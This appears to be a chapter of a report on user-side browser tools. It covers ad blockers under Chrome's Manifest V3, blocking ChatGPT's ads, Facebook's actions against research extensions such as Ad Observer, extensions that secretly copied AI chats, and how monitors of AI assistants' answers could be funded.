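The V2 blockers stopped an average of 1.46 ads per site and the V3 blockers 1.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The V3 blockers stopped more trackers, 16.3 per site compared with 14.5, because two of the four products had improved. Running all four together did not make them less effective, although their makers had feared problems from the shared limit.

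Two further samples, of 191 and 185 sites, included small organisations and sites ranked below the top million. Neither showed a loss of ad blocking. The drawbacks of V3 were mostly cosmetic. When two reviewers compared screenshots of 100 cases, the V3 blockers had left empty boxes in about 21% of them and the V2 blockers in none.

This result reflects years of adaptation as well as Chrome's new requirements. AdGuard converted its filtering rules to Chrome's format, and uBlock Origin Lite was built to filter without relying on the background program. The makers of Adblock Plus shut down its background program during testing to check that filtering continues. Google also raised its limit on filtering rules after blocker makers complained. The remaining limit may matter less than it seems, because earlier research found that a small share of a list's rules do most of the blocking.

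### What the average leaves out

Critics of V3 object that an average measured under default settings doesn't show what experienced users have lost. uBlock Origin lets a user block all scripts from other companies and then allow them site by site, while the Lite version offers much less of this control. Lukic and Papadopoulos acknowledge that they tested only default settings. They also report that blocker makers complain that some rules can no longer depend on which site the user is visiting.

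The other part of the objection is that V3 slows updates to filter lists. A V2 blocker could download a complete new list whenever volunteers changed it, but a V3 blocker receives most of its rules inside the extension, so they change when the store distributes a new version. Between versions, it can add only a limited number of rules. Adblock Plus reduces the problem by sending users just the differences between the old list and the new one. On most news sites, a list that is a few days old probably works almost as well as a new one, but during YouTube's campaign a list could be out of date within hours.

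The experiment could not measure this disadvantage well. Lukic and Papadopoulos started with 1,000 websites and dropped those that gave no consistent results, including sites that took measures against ad blockers. This left 924 sites and excluded those that effectively resisted ad blocking, where quick updates matter most. They also chose blockers that had moved to V3 early and had at least a million users of the V2 version, so the results can't show how many smaller makers gave up.

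A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the two versions are equal. The researchers' statistical test treated the two groups as if they had visited different websites, although both visited the same ones. Comparing the groups site by site would have been more sensitive. Adblock Plus came closest to a significant loss under V3 (p = 0.09), and users who ran the other three blockers alongside it stopped 0.28 more ads per site, a significant gain. V3 seems to have weakened blockers little or not at all on ordinary sites, but its effect on sites that actively resist blockers is still unknown.

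### A gap that blockers missed

Comparing two versions of a blocker also can't reveal a failure that both share. Ukani and colleagues looked for such a failure in local frames. A frame is a small page inside a larger one, and most frames load from a web address, which a blocker can use to identify whose content the frame holds. A local frame starts empty, with no ordinary address, and the surrounding page fills it, so a blocker should treat it as part of that page. Several blockers treated it as part of a different site or gave no protection inside it.

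The researchers tested six popular privacy tools and found 19 flaws, with at least one in each tool. A website could use a local frame to avoid all of the Brave browser's filter-list protections on iPhones. In uBlock Origin Lite and the Adblock Plus app for iPhones, the rules for hiding ads could fail to hide those in a local frame.

They then visited 21,965 websites and found local frames on 56% of them. Developers use local frames for many ordinary purposes, so having one is not by itself a sign of evasion. But on 14.3% of all the sites, local frames made requests that the filter lists would normally stop. Ukani and colleagues couldn't tell whether any site did this to avoid blockers. An advertising trade body had already recommended similar frames for ads in 2008.

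After the researchers reported the flaws, the makers of Brave, AdGuard, DuckDuckGo and Safari fixed their tools, while those of uBlock Origin Lite and Adblock Plus acknowledged the reports. The gap may have lasted so long partly because users can't see a tracker that gets through. DuckDuckGo had a different flaw that is particularly relevant to monitors. It blocked the trackers in local frames but left them out of its report to the user.

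### Ads in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will be labelled and separate from the answer, and that they will not influence it. In October, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) that the ads had reached 89 countries and that, at the end of August, they were bringing in $1 billion a year.

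Existing blockers could hide these ads from the start. Adblock Plus reports that it and AdBlock, which is from the same company, blocked about 25 million ads on ChatGPT between 30 April, when counting began, and 17 August 2026. *Ads are coming to AI. So far we've blocked 16 million* (Cornelius, 2026) gave the count as 16 million on 9 July. The two blockers averaged about 1.6 million ads a week over the full period but blocked almost 2.8 million in the last week. OpenAI launched ads in five more countries that week, so the increase may reflect more advertising rather than better blocking.

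According to Adblock Plus' *AI Block-O-Meter*, when a public filter rule matches an ad, the browser reports which page the rule acted on, and the blocker assigns the ad to ChatGPT if the page belongs to ChatGPT. The same rule hides the ad, so the company counts each match as one ad blocked. It doesn't collect prompts, answers or full web addresses, and it adds a little random noise to the totals to protect privacy. The live counter updates daily and advances between updates at a recent average rate.

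Adblock Plus describes the total as a minimum, because the filters can't fully capture ads written into an answer. But the company has an interest in reporting a large number, and the counter records events rather than people or distinct ads, so an ad that matched a rule twice could be counted twice. More importantly, although the total shows that blocking works on a large scale, nobody can calculate what share of ads the blockers caught without knowing how many these users would otherwise have seen.

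### Easy on the web, hard in apps

ChatGPT's ads are easy to block in a browser. Ad-Shield's *Can Adblockers Block Ads in ChatGPT and Other LLM Chat Apps?* (2026) explains that each ad is a separate page element with a predictable name, so a single hiding rule can remove it. Ad-Shield sells publishers ways to recover revenue lost to ad blockers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well blockers work. Blocking the request that loads an ad would be harder, because the ads appear to come from the same domain as the answers, and blocking all traffic from that domain would stop ChatGPT too.

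The ads are also technically separate from the answers. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI uses one system to write the answer and another to choose the ad, so that a slow or broken advertising service doesn't delay the answer. If an ad arrives too late, ChatGPT doesn't show it. This design also makes it less likely that hiding an ad will damage the answer. The legal part of Storey and colleagues' argument seems to apply here as well, because OpenAI's promise to label its ads, which helps users recognise them, also makes them easier for filters to find.

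Volunteers still have to keep up with new formats. OpenAI confirmed in October that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). An OpenAI help page describes another test, in which several images appear while ChatGPT generates a picture. An existing rule for the box below an answer may not match either format.

Phone and desktop apps are a bigger obstacle, because browser extensions don't work in them. *How to Block Ads on ChatGPT*, a guide from the ad-blocker maker Ghostery, recommends opening ChatGPT in a phone browser that accepts extensions, such as Firefox, since Chrome on Android doesn't accept them. AdGuard's *ChatGPT ads hit the Web* calls blocking in Android apps "much more tricky". Some tools filter all of a phone's traffic, including from apps, but they usually filter by domain and can't separate ads from answers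 when both come from the same domain.

OpenAI lets users avoid ads by paying for a higher plan, or by turning ads off on the free plan and accepting fewer messages a day. Its announcement doesn't mention ad blockers, and neither Adblock Plus nor Ghostery reports any attempt by OpenAI to detect or stop them.

This tolerance may not last. In the busiest week of the count, the two blockers hid about three ads per thousand weekly ChatGPT users, so OpenAI has had little to gain from acting against them. YouTube had carried ads for more than a decade before it began its campaign against ad blockers. Cornelius Witt, who also writes for Adblock Plus's blog, argues in TechRadar's *The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson* that AI advertising is repeating the mistakes that led to the earlier conflict over ad blocking.

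### Which advantages monitors share

Manifest V3 is a smaller problem for monitors that read replies than for ad blockers. It restricts how extensions can block requests, but these monitors mainly need to read the page, which content scripts can still do. V3 extensions can also still observe requests. The 30-second shutdown may disrupt a monitor that keeps a record of a long conversation in memory, but its developer can have it save the record to the user's device.

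Like ad blockers, monitors could also rely on a public list maintained by volunteers. The list would record where each assistant's page puts its messages, links and model names, so after a redesign one volunteer could repair many monitors by updating it. It could be far shorter than EasyList because there are only a few major assistants.

Failures in a monitor are harder to notice than failures in an ad blocker. Someone who sees an ad knows the blocker has failed and can report it, but a user who gets no warning about a flattering or false answer may assume the answer is fine. The local-frame flaws show how long a failure can last when users can't see it. To find such failures, a monitor's maker would have to test it regularly on answers known to be bad, which volunteers are less likely to do without pay.

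Detection can also cost more for a remote reader, which pays for an AI model to check each reply, than for a browser, which can apply a filter rule millions of times at almost no cost once someone has written it. Blocker makers face the same expense if they try to remove ads from within answers. AdGuard's *ChatGPT might be getting ads soon* links to a demonstration that does this, but Ad-Shield argues that running a second model on every reply would be too expensive at scale. Some blockers also take money from advertisers to let certain ads through, which would be hard to reconcile with a monitor's purpose.

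Ad blockers have far more users than monitors do, which gives their makers influence. The eight versions that Lukic and Papadopoulos tested had more than 133 million users together, and Google consulted blocker makers before it raised the rule limit. The makers of a monitor with five users can't expect the same treatment. Ad blockers also work on millions of websites, so they remain useful even if one site defeats them. A monitor for ChatGPT reads one page, which OpenAI can change at any time. YouTube's campaign is therefore a better guide to what a monitor might face than the average across 924 websites.

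Competition between browsers helps monitors only partly. The makers of Firefox and Safari have said they will keep supporting V2 extensions, and Brave and Vivaldi have built-in blockers. If Chrome restricted monitors, users could switch to one of these browsers, provided the monitor's developer supported it. But even if a browser supports an extension, problems with its store can make the extension harder to get. uBlock Origin Lite left Firefox's store in late 2024 after its developer had a dispute with the store, although users could still install it manually. Switching browsers also doesn't help people who use ChatGPT's app.

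Ad blockers and monitors of AI assistants differ most in what a company can withhold from them. An ad has to reach the user's screen to earn money, so a blocker always has something to find. The text of an answer also has to reach the screen, so a monitor that checks only this text shares much of the advantage that Storey and colleagues described. Monitors that need the model's name or the list of searches lack this advantage, because the provider can stop sending that information and no filter list can recover it. Testers also lack it, because the provider can cancel their access.

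## Research tools that social media companies shut out

Before AI assistants were common, researchers and journalists built monitors for social media. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube show each user a different selection of posts, videos and ads, so outsiders could study the selection only if users shared what they saw. Several projects asked volunteers to install software that copied parts of their pages to a research server. These projects were record pools, in the terms used here, and some met far more resistance than ad blockers have met so far on ChatGPT.

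### ProPublica's ad collector

In 2017 nobody could look up the political ads that Facebook showed to other people. That September ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, released a browser extension that copied ads from volunteers' news feeds into a public database. The extension also opened the menu beside each ad and read Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanation, which gives some of the criteria the advertiser used to choose its audience. ProPublica reported that more than 16,000 participants collected more than 100,000 political ads.

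ProPublica's extension recognised ads by the word "Sponsored". In 2018 Facebook added invisible letters to the page's code, so programs read "SpSonSsoSredS" while people still saw "Sponsored". In August of that year a Facebook manager told ProPublica that its project served an important purpose but that Facebook would start enforcing its terms of service. In January 2019 Facebook blocked software from opening the explanation attached to each ad. Browsers mark each click as coming from a person or a program, and Facebook's new code rejected clicks from programs only on the button that opened the explanation. Programs could still like pages and click on ads. Tools from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and from the British group Who Targets Me stopped working in the same month.

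Facebook described the change as a routine update to guard against plug-ins that could expose people's information. The company was under pressure to control outsiders' access to data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected information about users' friends for a political consultancy. In posts reproduced in Nieman Lab's *Facebook roadblocks ProPublica's ad transparency tool* (2019), Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos argued that press coverage of the scandal had helped make researchers' work harder.

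The block on clicks was temporary. ProPublica's project passed to two other newsrooms, The Globe and Mail and Quartz, and then to New York University (NYU), where researchers built a successor that again recorded how advertisers had targeted each ad.

### Facebook's demand and the ban

The successor, Ad Observer, came out in 2020 and covered ads on Facebook and YouTube. Laura Edelson, then a doctoral student, and Damon McCoy, a professor of computer science, ran it. They combined its data with Facebook's archive of political ads, the Ad Library, on a public website called the Ad Observatory.

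On 16 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook wrote to the researchers that the project broke its ban on bulk data collection. About 6,500 volunteers were using the extension at the time, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). Facebook gave the researchers until 30 November to switch off the extension and delete the donated data. They refused. Lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University represented them, and negotiations continued into the following summer.

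On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Mike Clark, a product director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and other data, including data about people who had never installed it. He added that Facebook had offered the researchers a safer and more complete set of data on election ads, which they had declined.

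Carroll (2021) pointed out in *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* that the ban came hours after Edelson told Facebook the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The timing suggests that this research prompted the ban, but the negotiations had also just failed, which would explain the timing equally well.

### The argument about privacy

Much of the dispute was about whose data the Ad Observer extension collected without their consent. In *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, Edelson (2021) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that these people were advertisers. Ad Observer recorded the names and pages of advertisers such as ExxonMobil or Biden for President, and Facebook treats ads as public. Facebook had also suggested that the extension could reveal who had liked or commented on an ad. In a letter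 from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021), three senators replied that both the NYU team and outside researchers had found that the extension collected nothing outside the ad's frame, and asked Facebook for evidence to the contrary.

Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that its staff reviewed the extension's code, consent screens and overall design before recommending it to Firefox users. They found that Ad Observer collected ads, targeting information and related technical data, but no personal posts or information about users' friends. Volunteers could inspect what it had collected, and sharing demographic details was off by default. Mozilla was not a neutral party, since Facebook had broken Mozilla's own ad tool in 2019. But Ad Observer's code was public, so Facebook could have identified any lines that collected private data.

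Clark had also written that Facebook acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had imposed the order after Cambridge Analytica. A Facebook spokesman soon conceded to Wired that the order was not the reason for disabling the accounts. The Lincoln Daily News reported that the order required Facebook to have a privacy programme, and that the researchers had broken that programme's rules. On 5 August Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, called the original claim "inaccurate" in a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter removed Facebook's legal excuse but did not require it to restore the accounts, because the FTC does not settle individual disputes between Facebook and others.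 The accounts were still closed when Edelson testified nearly eight weeks later.

Facebook had some grounds for caution. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argued that the company was right on the central issue but handled it almost entirely wrongly. A rule that lets users hand over whatever is on their screens would also cover their friends' posts, and a platform with billions of users can't easily inspect every extension. Even Mozilla accepted that deciding which outsiders to allow is difficult. These concerns support general caution, but they are a weak reason to ban a tool whose code others had already checked. According to reports that the senators cited, the data Facebook offered as a substitute covered only the three months before the election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people.

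### What the ban stopped

Fortune (2021) reported that the extension was still sending the researchers data after the ban, and Edelson told the House committee that the suspension had not affected it.

The researchers lost access to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, and to the API of the Ad Library. In an interview in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), Edelson said that the library was the Ad Observatory's primary source, because the extension's 16,000 users saw only a tiny part of the millions of political ads that run each year. The ban shut down the public website and a private tool that civil society groups used to look for misinformation and hate, and it cut off the data that the team supplied to other researchers. It also made the extension less useful, because the team needed the library's data to check whether ads that volunteers saw were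 missing from it. The team had found more than 100,000 missing political ads this way.

Edelson took Facebook's decision to close the researchers' accounts, rather than act against the extension, as a sign that privacy was a pretext. If Facebook had believed that the extension harmed users, she argued, it would have sued, blocked it technically or asked the Chrome and Firefox stores to remove it. But a lawsuit against university researchers would have been slow and embarrassing, and Facebook could close accounts without approval from a court or a browser maker. It may have chosen the easiest option, whatever its motive.

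In September 2021, weeks after the Ad Observer researchers lost their accounts, Facebook added superfluous code to the labels that screen readers use to describe a page. Monitors also relied on those labels to find ads. According to The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021), Ad Observer's data fell sharply, then returned to normal after the team repaired the extension. Facebook denied that it had made any change to block research projects.

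NYU Tandon's *New, enhanced AdObservatory.org provides transparency & insights on digital political spending* (2022) announced a new version of the Ad Observatory, which opened exactly a year after the ban. Ad Observer is still available but has lost most of its users. The Firefox store page for *Ad Observer*, by the Online Political Transparency Project at NYU, showed 556 users in June 2026 and 471 in August. These figures leave out Chrome, but the developers had not updated the Firefox version since November 2022, so it may no longer collect much from Facebook's pages.

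### Two tools that a letter or a meeting ended

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated systems, started its Instagram project on 3 March 2020. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that copied their Instagram feeds, and the group used the data to study which pictures the platform favoured. In May 2021 Facebook, Instagram's owner, asked for a meeting. It told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and European privacy law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures by people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter.

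AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted those people's data on arrival. That is a good safeguard, but the data had still left the volunteers' browsers. The group ended the project on 13 July 2021 because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. It deleted the data it had collected, apart from anonymised copies held by its media partners. Facebook disputes part of this account, and a spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them." An organisation with little money may still take Facebook's words as a threat, and the project ended either way.

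Louis Barclay's Unfollow Everything was a tool for changing Facebook rather than monitoring it. It automatically unfollowed all of a user's friends, groups and pages, which emptied the news feed without ending the friendships. Barclay published it in Chrome's store in July 2020. Thousands of people used it, and researchers at the University of Neuchâtel began studying how going without the feed affected people's happiness. A year later Facebook's lawyers sent him a letter objecting to "mass following and unfollowing", according to Innovation Village's *Facebook bans developer Louis Barclay behind Unfollow Everything tool*. The company also closed his accounts and demanded that he never again make a tool for any of its services.

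Barclay lived in Britain, where he would have had to pay Facebook's legal costs if he lost in court. He therefore withdrew the extension, which also ended its use in the Swiss study, as he explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Banned Me for Life Because I Help People Use It Less*. Ethan Zuckerman, an American professor, later planned a successor but feared a lawsuit, so he held it back and sued Meta first, as the institute's *New Lawsuit Seeks to Wrestle Control of Newsfeed From Meta* announced.

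### Two tools that met less resistance

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, paid more than 1,000 people to run Citizen Browser, a desktop program that opened Facebook under their accounts one to three times a day and recorded its recommendations. *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes unusually careful privacy protections. Software removed names, photos and comments before any journalist saw the data, the originals were deleted after a month, and a security firm audited the system. Even so, about 95% of the people The Markup approached did not complete registration. Some lacked a suitable computer, and many did not trust an outsider's program on theirs.

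Facebook is not known to have demanded that Citizen Browser stop, but the page change of September 2021 also reduced the data it collected. Social Media Today's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* describes the difficulty as temporary. Citizen Browser used the same screen-reader labels to find the personal details it had to remove, so such a change could have weakened its privacy protection as well as its data collection.

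Mozilla's RegretsReporter, released in September 2020, let people report YouTube videos that they wished the site had not recommended. A first study in 2021 used data from 37,380 volunteers. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* used data from another 22,722 to show that YouTube's feedback buttons did little to change its recommendations. YouTube is not known to have acted against the extension. According to the extension's store page, YouTube changed its algorithm and released more information after the first study.

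| Tool | Means used against it | How long it lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's ad collector (Facebook) | Disguised labels, a request to stop, a block on automated clicks | From September 2017, under four owners in turn | Over 100,000 political ads and a successor, Ad Observer |
| Ad Observer (Facebook, YouTube) | Demand to stop and delete data, then loss of accounts and official data | From 2020; still in Firefox's store in August 2026 | The extension, a public dataset and a rebuilt website |
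| AlgorithmWatch's project (Instagram) | Claims that it broke the terms and privacy law, with a warning of "more formal engagement" | 16 months, to July 2021 | Published findings and anonymised data |
| Citizen Browser (Facebook) | A page change; Facebook denies that research was the target | From 2020 to at least September 2021 | Published findings |
| Unfollow Everything (Facebook) | Lawyers' letter and a lifetime ban for the developer | About a year, to 2021 | No tool that users could install |
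| RegretsReporter (YouTube) | None known | From September 2020; still in Firefox's store in July 2026 | The extension, two studies and a dataset |

### What six cases can show

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often platforms attack monitors, because newspapers report when Facebook bans researchers but not when an extension works for another year without trouble. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) lists a growing set of tools for research with donated data, including Port, the Data Donation Module and Dona, which handles messages from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. Most of them have attracted no public dispute. However, they work differently from a monitor that reads live pages, so their survival is only weak evidence that platforms would leave such a monitor alone.

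Failures can also go unreported. AlgorithmWatch announced the end of its project only after the NYU ban made news, and it suspects there are other cases nobody knows about. A developer who gives up after one letter has good reason not to mention it. The public record therefore probably omits both tools that platforms left alone and tools that shut down early, and nobody knows which group is larger.

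The six cases are also less independent than they look. Facebook was the platform in every dispute, and it was dealing with the aftermath of a privacy scandal. All the disputes began before European law gave researchers a right to some platform data. RegretsReporter may have had an easier time because the company it monitored was more tolerant, its maker had more money and lawyers, or its subject mattered less to the platform's customers. Edelson thought that Facebook singled out Ad Observer because the tool, unlike other monitors of Facebook, published how advertisers chose their audiences.

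Ad Observer's developers last updated its Firefox version on 14 November 2022, after a long fight with the platform it monitored. Mozilla last updated RegretsReporter, which had not been through such a fight, just over six weeks later, on 29 December. Research projects often end when a grant or a study does, so platform resistance is not necessarily the reason an extension has few users and is no longer updated.

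The cases show that a platform can cut off a tool's makers without stopping the tool, as Facebook did with Ad Observer, and that a legal warning can shut down a tool that still works.

### What a provider could reach

A provider of AI assistants controls access to its accounts and API, just as Facebook controlled researchers' access to the Ad Library. A ban would stop a tester outright. It would also cut off the analysis in a remote reader that depends on the provider's models, as Safety Nudges does. Such a reader could switch to a model that anyone can download, but its detection might be weaker.

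A local reader would be less affected if OpenAI closed its developer's account, because copies already installed would go on reading ChatGPT's pages. The developer would need another way to see a redesign and test a repair, perhaps through volunteers or colleagues whose accounts still worked. This would be inconvenient, but the NYU team's repair in September 2021 suggests that it can be done.

Installed software is much less secure against pressure on its maker. Barclay's extension and AlgorithmWatch's project both worked until their makers gave up, and a shared pool of records stops working when its server shuts down. Public code helps because someone else can take over. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook goes after the creator of InstaPy* reports that the developer of a program that automates Instagram likes received a legal demand, but anyone could still download the program and run it without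 him. A monitor that needs no server could also survive its maker's withdrawal, at least until the platform's next redesign.

AI assistant providers would also find it harder than social media companies to object on behalf of people who never consented. A feed is full of other people's posts, which gave Facebook its best argument against AlgorithmWatch, but a chat normally has one human participant, who can agree to share it. The objection would still have some force when users paste in a friend's messages or describe a relative's illness, and a monitor that sends whole conversations to a server would have to address it.

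Companies could target users next. Facebook's 2019 code notified the company whenever it detected an ad transparency tool, and AlgorithmWatch designed its extension so that Facebook could not identify the volunteers. In describing these disputes, the tools' developers do not mention any volunteer losing an account, but Facebook had little reason to anger thousands of its users when it could pressure a handful of developers.

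## Tools that spied on their users or took money from the other side

Facebook's privacy objection to Ad Observer was weak because outsiders had checked the extension's code. Since 2025, security researchers have caught other extensions doing much of what Facebook said it feared, but with AI chats instead of news feeds. Some of these extensions promised to protect their users.

### The "AI protection" in Urban VPN

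Urban VPN Proxy was a free browser extension that hid users' locations by sending their traffic through other servers. In December 2025 Koi, a security company, reported that the extension had been copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants since an update on 9 July. Three other products from the same publisher contained the same code, and together the four had more than 8 million installations in the Chrome and Edge stores.

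When a user opened an assistant's page, the extension replaced the browser functions the page used to send and receive data. Every prompt and reply then passed through the extension's code, which sent a copy to Urban VPN's servers with the time and the name of the model. The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

Urban VPN's store listing also advertised "AI protection", a simple user-side monitor that warned users about personal details in their prompts and unsafe links in the assistant's replies. The copying continued even if users turned these warnings off.

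The setup screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" but gave protection as the reason for processing it. Only the privacy policy explained that the company disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes" and shared browsing data with BIScience, an affiliated data broker. People who had installed the extension before July never saw the new setup screen, because their browsers updated the extension automatically.

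Koi sells a product that detects such extensions, and its total is the number of installations, not the number of people whose chats Urban VPN copied. But Urban VPN's privacy policy confirms that it collected chats. What the buyers received is less clear. According to The Hacker News, Urban VPN promised in the policy to remove identifying details before most secondary uses but admitted that it could not guarantee this. The four products had disappeared from Chrome's store by 18 December and from Edge's by 23 December. Google had withdrawn its "Featured" badge from them the day before they left Chrome's store, but outsiders don't know whether Google or the publisher removed them.

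### Fake assistants and working ad blockers

The Hacker News (2026) reported on two more extensions, with 600,000 and 300,000 users, that posed as AI assistants and copied conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Microsoft detected them in more than 20,000 organisations. Users could refuse the data collection, but later updates switched it back on. The Hacker News also reported that two established companies, Similarweb and Sensor Tower, collect AI chats. Similarweb, which sells data on web traffic, disclosed the practice in its terms. Sensor Tower collects chats through its extension Stayfocusd.

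The ChatGPT Ad Blocker extension dates from 10 February 2026, the day after OpenAI began showing ads. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) found that its ad blocking was switched off, while other code copied the ChatGPT page and sent it to a private channel on Discord, a chat service. DomainTools describes this as theft of full conversations. However, the code redacted any piece of text longer than 150 characters, which would have removed many of ChatGPT's paragraphs and left short prompts intact. The copies were labelled as ad reports, so the extension may have been a careless tool for reporting missed ads. Either way, it could send parts of users' chats to a stranger.

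Two other extensions, Smart Adblocker and Adblock for Browser, did block ads, but they also logged conversations on eight AI services. The research group MalExt Sentry discovered the logging in June 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*. The extensions had about 90,000 users in total. They stored up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each reply, and asked for consent to "Enhanced Protection" without mentioning AI chats.

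Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) adds that the operator could choose new targets from a server without updating the extension. Meta AI was not in the extensions' code but was already in the server's instructions. The Firefox versions carried a formal declaration that they collected no data. 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reports that in July a tool for improving prompts, with about 100,000 users, was found to be collecting chats on nine AI services.

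### What popular AI extensions send out

Extensions can also expose private data even when their developers don't intend to steal it. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) studied popular browser extensions that add an AI assistant, nine in the published version. Nearly all of them work like a remote reader, though they are not monitors.

The researchers visited ten public and ten private kinds of website, using their own accounts for private pages such as medical records. They asked each assistant to summarise the page and answer a question about it while a program on the same laptop decrypted and recorded everything that left the browser.

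Several assistants sent the full contents of private pages, including medical histories and students' grades. Merlin also sent a social security number that the researchers had typed into a US tax form, and it passed users' questions to Google Analytics. HARPA AI sent medical and student records although its store page stated "we do not collect or sell userdata". Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server fetched the page without the user's login, so it never received the private version.

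Some of this collection was necessary, because an assistant has to read a page to summarise it. In an early version of the study, none of the extensions tracked ordinary clicks and scrolling when they were not in use. But Merlin did not need the social security number to summarise the form, or Google Analytics to answer a question.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and generally does not cover a tool that a patient chooses to install. Vekaria and colleagues' claim that collecting medical records without proper consent clearly violates HIPAA is therefore doubtful. For the same reason, HIPAA would usually not protect someone whose monitor copied a conversation with ChatGPT about an illness.

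### How much of the platforms' objection survives

These cases make the privacy objection much stronger than it was against Ad Observer. A monitor that looks for hidden data, such as the name of the model, might intercept the page's traffic as Urban VPN did. A provider that detects the interception can't tell from the user's browser what the tool's maker will do with the text. A monitoring feature can even be an excuse to collect data. An anonymous researcher quoted by The Hacker News accused BIScience and its partners of adding features for users so that they could claim to need browsing data under Chrome's rules.

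But the cases also weaken the argument that users should leave the decision to platforms. Urban VPN Proxy had Google's "Featured" badge, which Google gives only after a review, and it copied conversations with Google's Gemini for months.

AI services also leak chats themselves. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 AI chat services and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that several of nine prominent services disclosed titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. Some also left links to conversations open, so a tracker could read the whole exchange. A provider that leaks chats has a weak claim to be protecting its users from monitors, though its leaks don't make an unsafe monitor safer.

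### Acceptable Ads

A monitor can be careful with data and still serve someone other than its users. Ad blocking is the longest-running example. Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, started its Acceptable Ads programme in 2011. The programme lets through clearly labelled ads that meet limits on size and placement. It is on by default, but users can turn it off.

Most participating websites pay nothing. Eyeo charges large companies, usually 30% of the extra revenue from ads that Adblock Plus would otherwise have blocked. In 2015 the Financial Times reported that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among those paying. Eyeo has claimed an audience of more than 300 million people, including users of other participating blockers.

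Eyeo argues that many people accept modest ads, that websites need revenue, and that the fees keep the blocker free for users. It applies the same criteria whether or not a company pays, and since 2017 a separate committee that includes user representatives has set those criteria. Users can opt out by changing one setting.

These are real safeguards, but Eyeo still earns more when its users see more ads, and most people never change a default setting. In 2025, researchers at New York University reported that people with Acceptable Ads switched on saw a larger share of problematic ads than people with no ad blocker. If that holds generally, the criteria control an ad's appearance better than its content.

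An equivalent programme for monitors would be harder to defend, because users can't tell when the maker has withheld a warning. If OpenAI paid a monitor to treat some kinds of product recommendation as acceptable, users might conclude that ChatGPT had improved.

### Honey

Honey is a free browser extension that looks for discount codes when people shop online. PayPal bought it for about $4 billion in a deal that closed in January 2020. Honey earns commission from shops through affiliate links, which record who sent a customer. Shops usually pay the owner of the last link used before the purchase.

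In December 2024 a YouTuber known as MegaLag accused Honey of replacing other people's affiliate links with its own at checkout. A reviewer whose video had led to a sale would lose the commission, even if Honey had found no discount. MegaLag also alleged that partner shops could control which codes Honey showed, so users missed better ones. PayPal replied that Honey followed industry practice, including the rule that the last link gets the credit. Within three months, Soares (2025) announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* that Chrome extensions could no longer add affiliate links without a direct benefit to the user, though the announcement didn't mention Honey.

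The lost commissions hurt reviewers and other creators, but the allegation about codes matters more for monitors because it concerns a tool that offers to find the best deal while the shop influences what it finds. A monitor that checked ChatGPT's shopping advice would have a similar conflict of interest if it earned commission on the alternatives it suggested.

### Who could pay for a monitor

A free monitor still costs money to run, and if it reads conversations on a remote server, its costs rise as it gains users. That server also receives conversations that data brokers and advertisers would pay for. Even if the original maker is honest, a later owner can use an automatic update to change how the monitor makes money.

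| Who pays | What could turn the maker against users | What could end the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | Little, as long as they can easily leave | Too few people pay |
| Donors | The wishes of a few large donors | Donations fall |
| Public bodies | Political pressure from the funder | The grant ends |
| Employers or schools | The buyer wants to see what people type | The buyer switches to a provider's own tool |
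| Providers, advertisers or data brokers | The payer gains from fewer warnings or more data | The payer finds a cheaper route |

Suppose a local reader needs £80,000 a year for one developer and basic costs. It would need 668 subscribers at £9.99 a month, the lower of the prices LiveScope charges for its fuller plans. If donors gave an average of £10 a year, it would need 8,000 donors, or 800,000 users if only one in a hundred donated. Ten schools or companies paying £8,000 a year each would raise the same amount.

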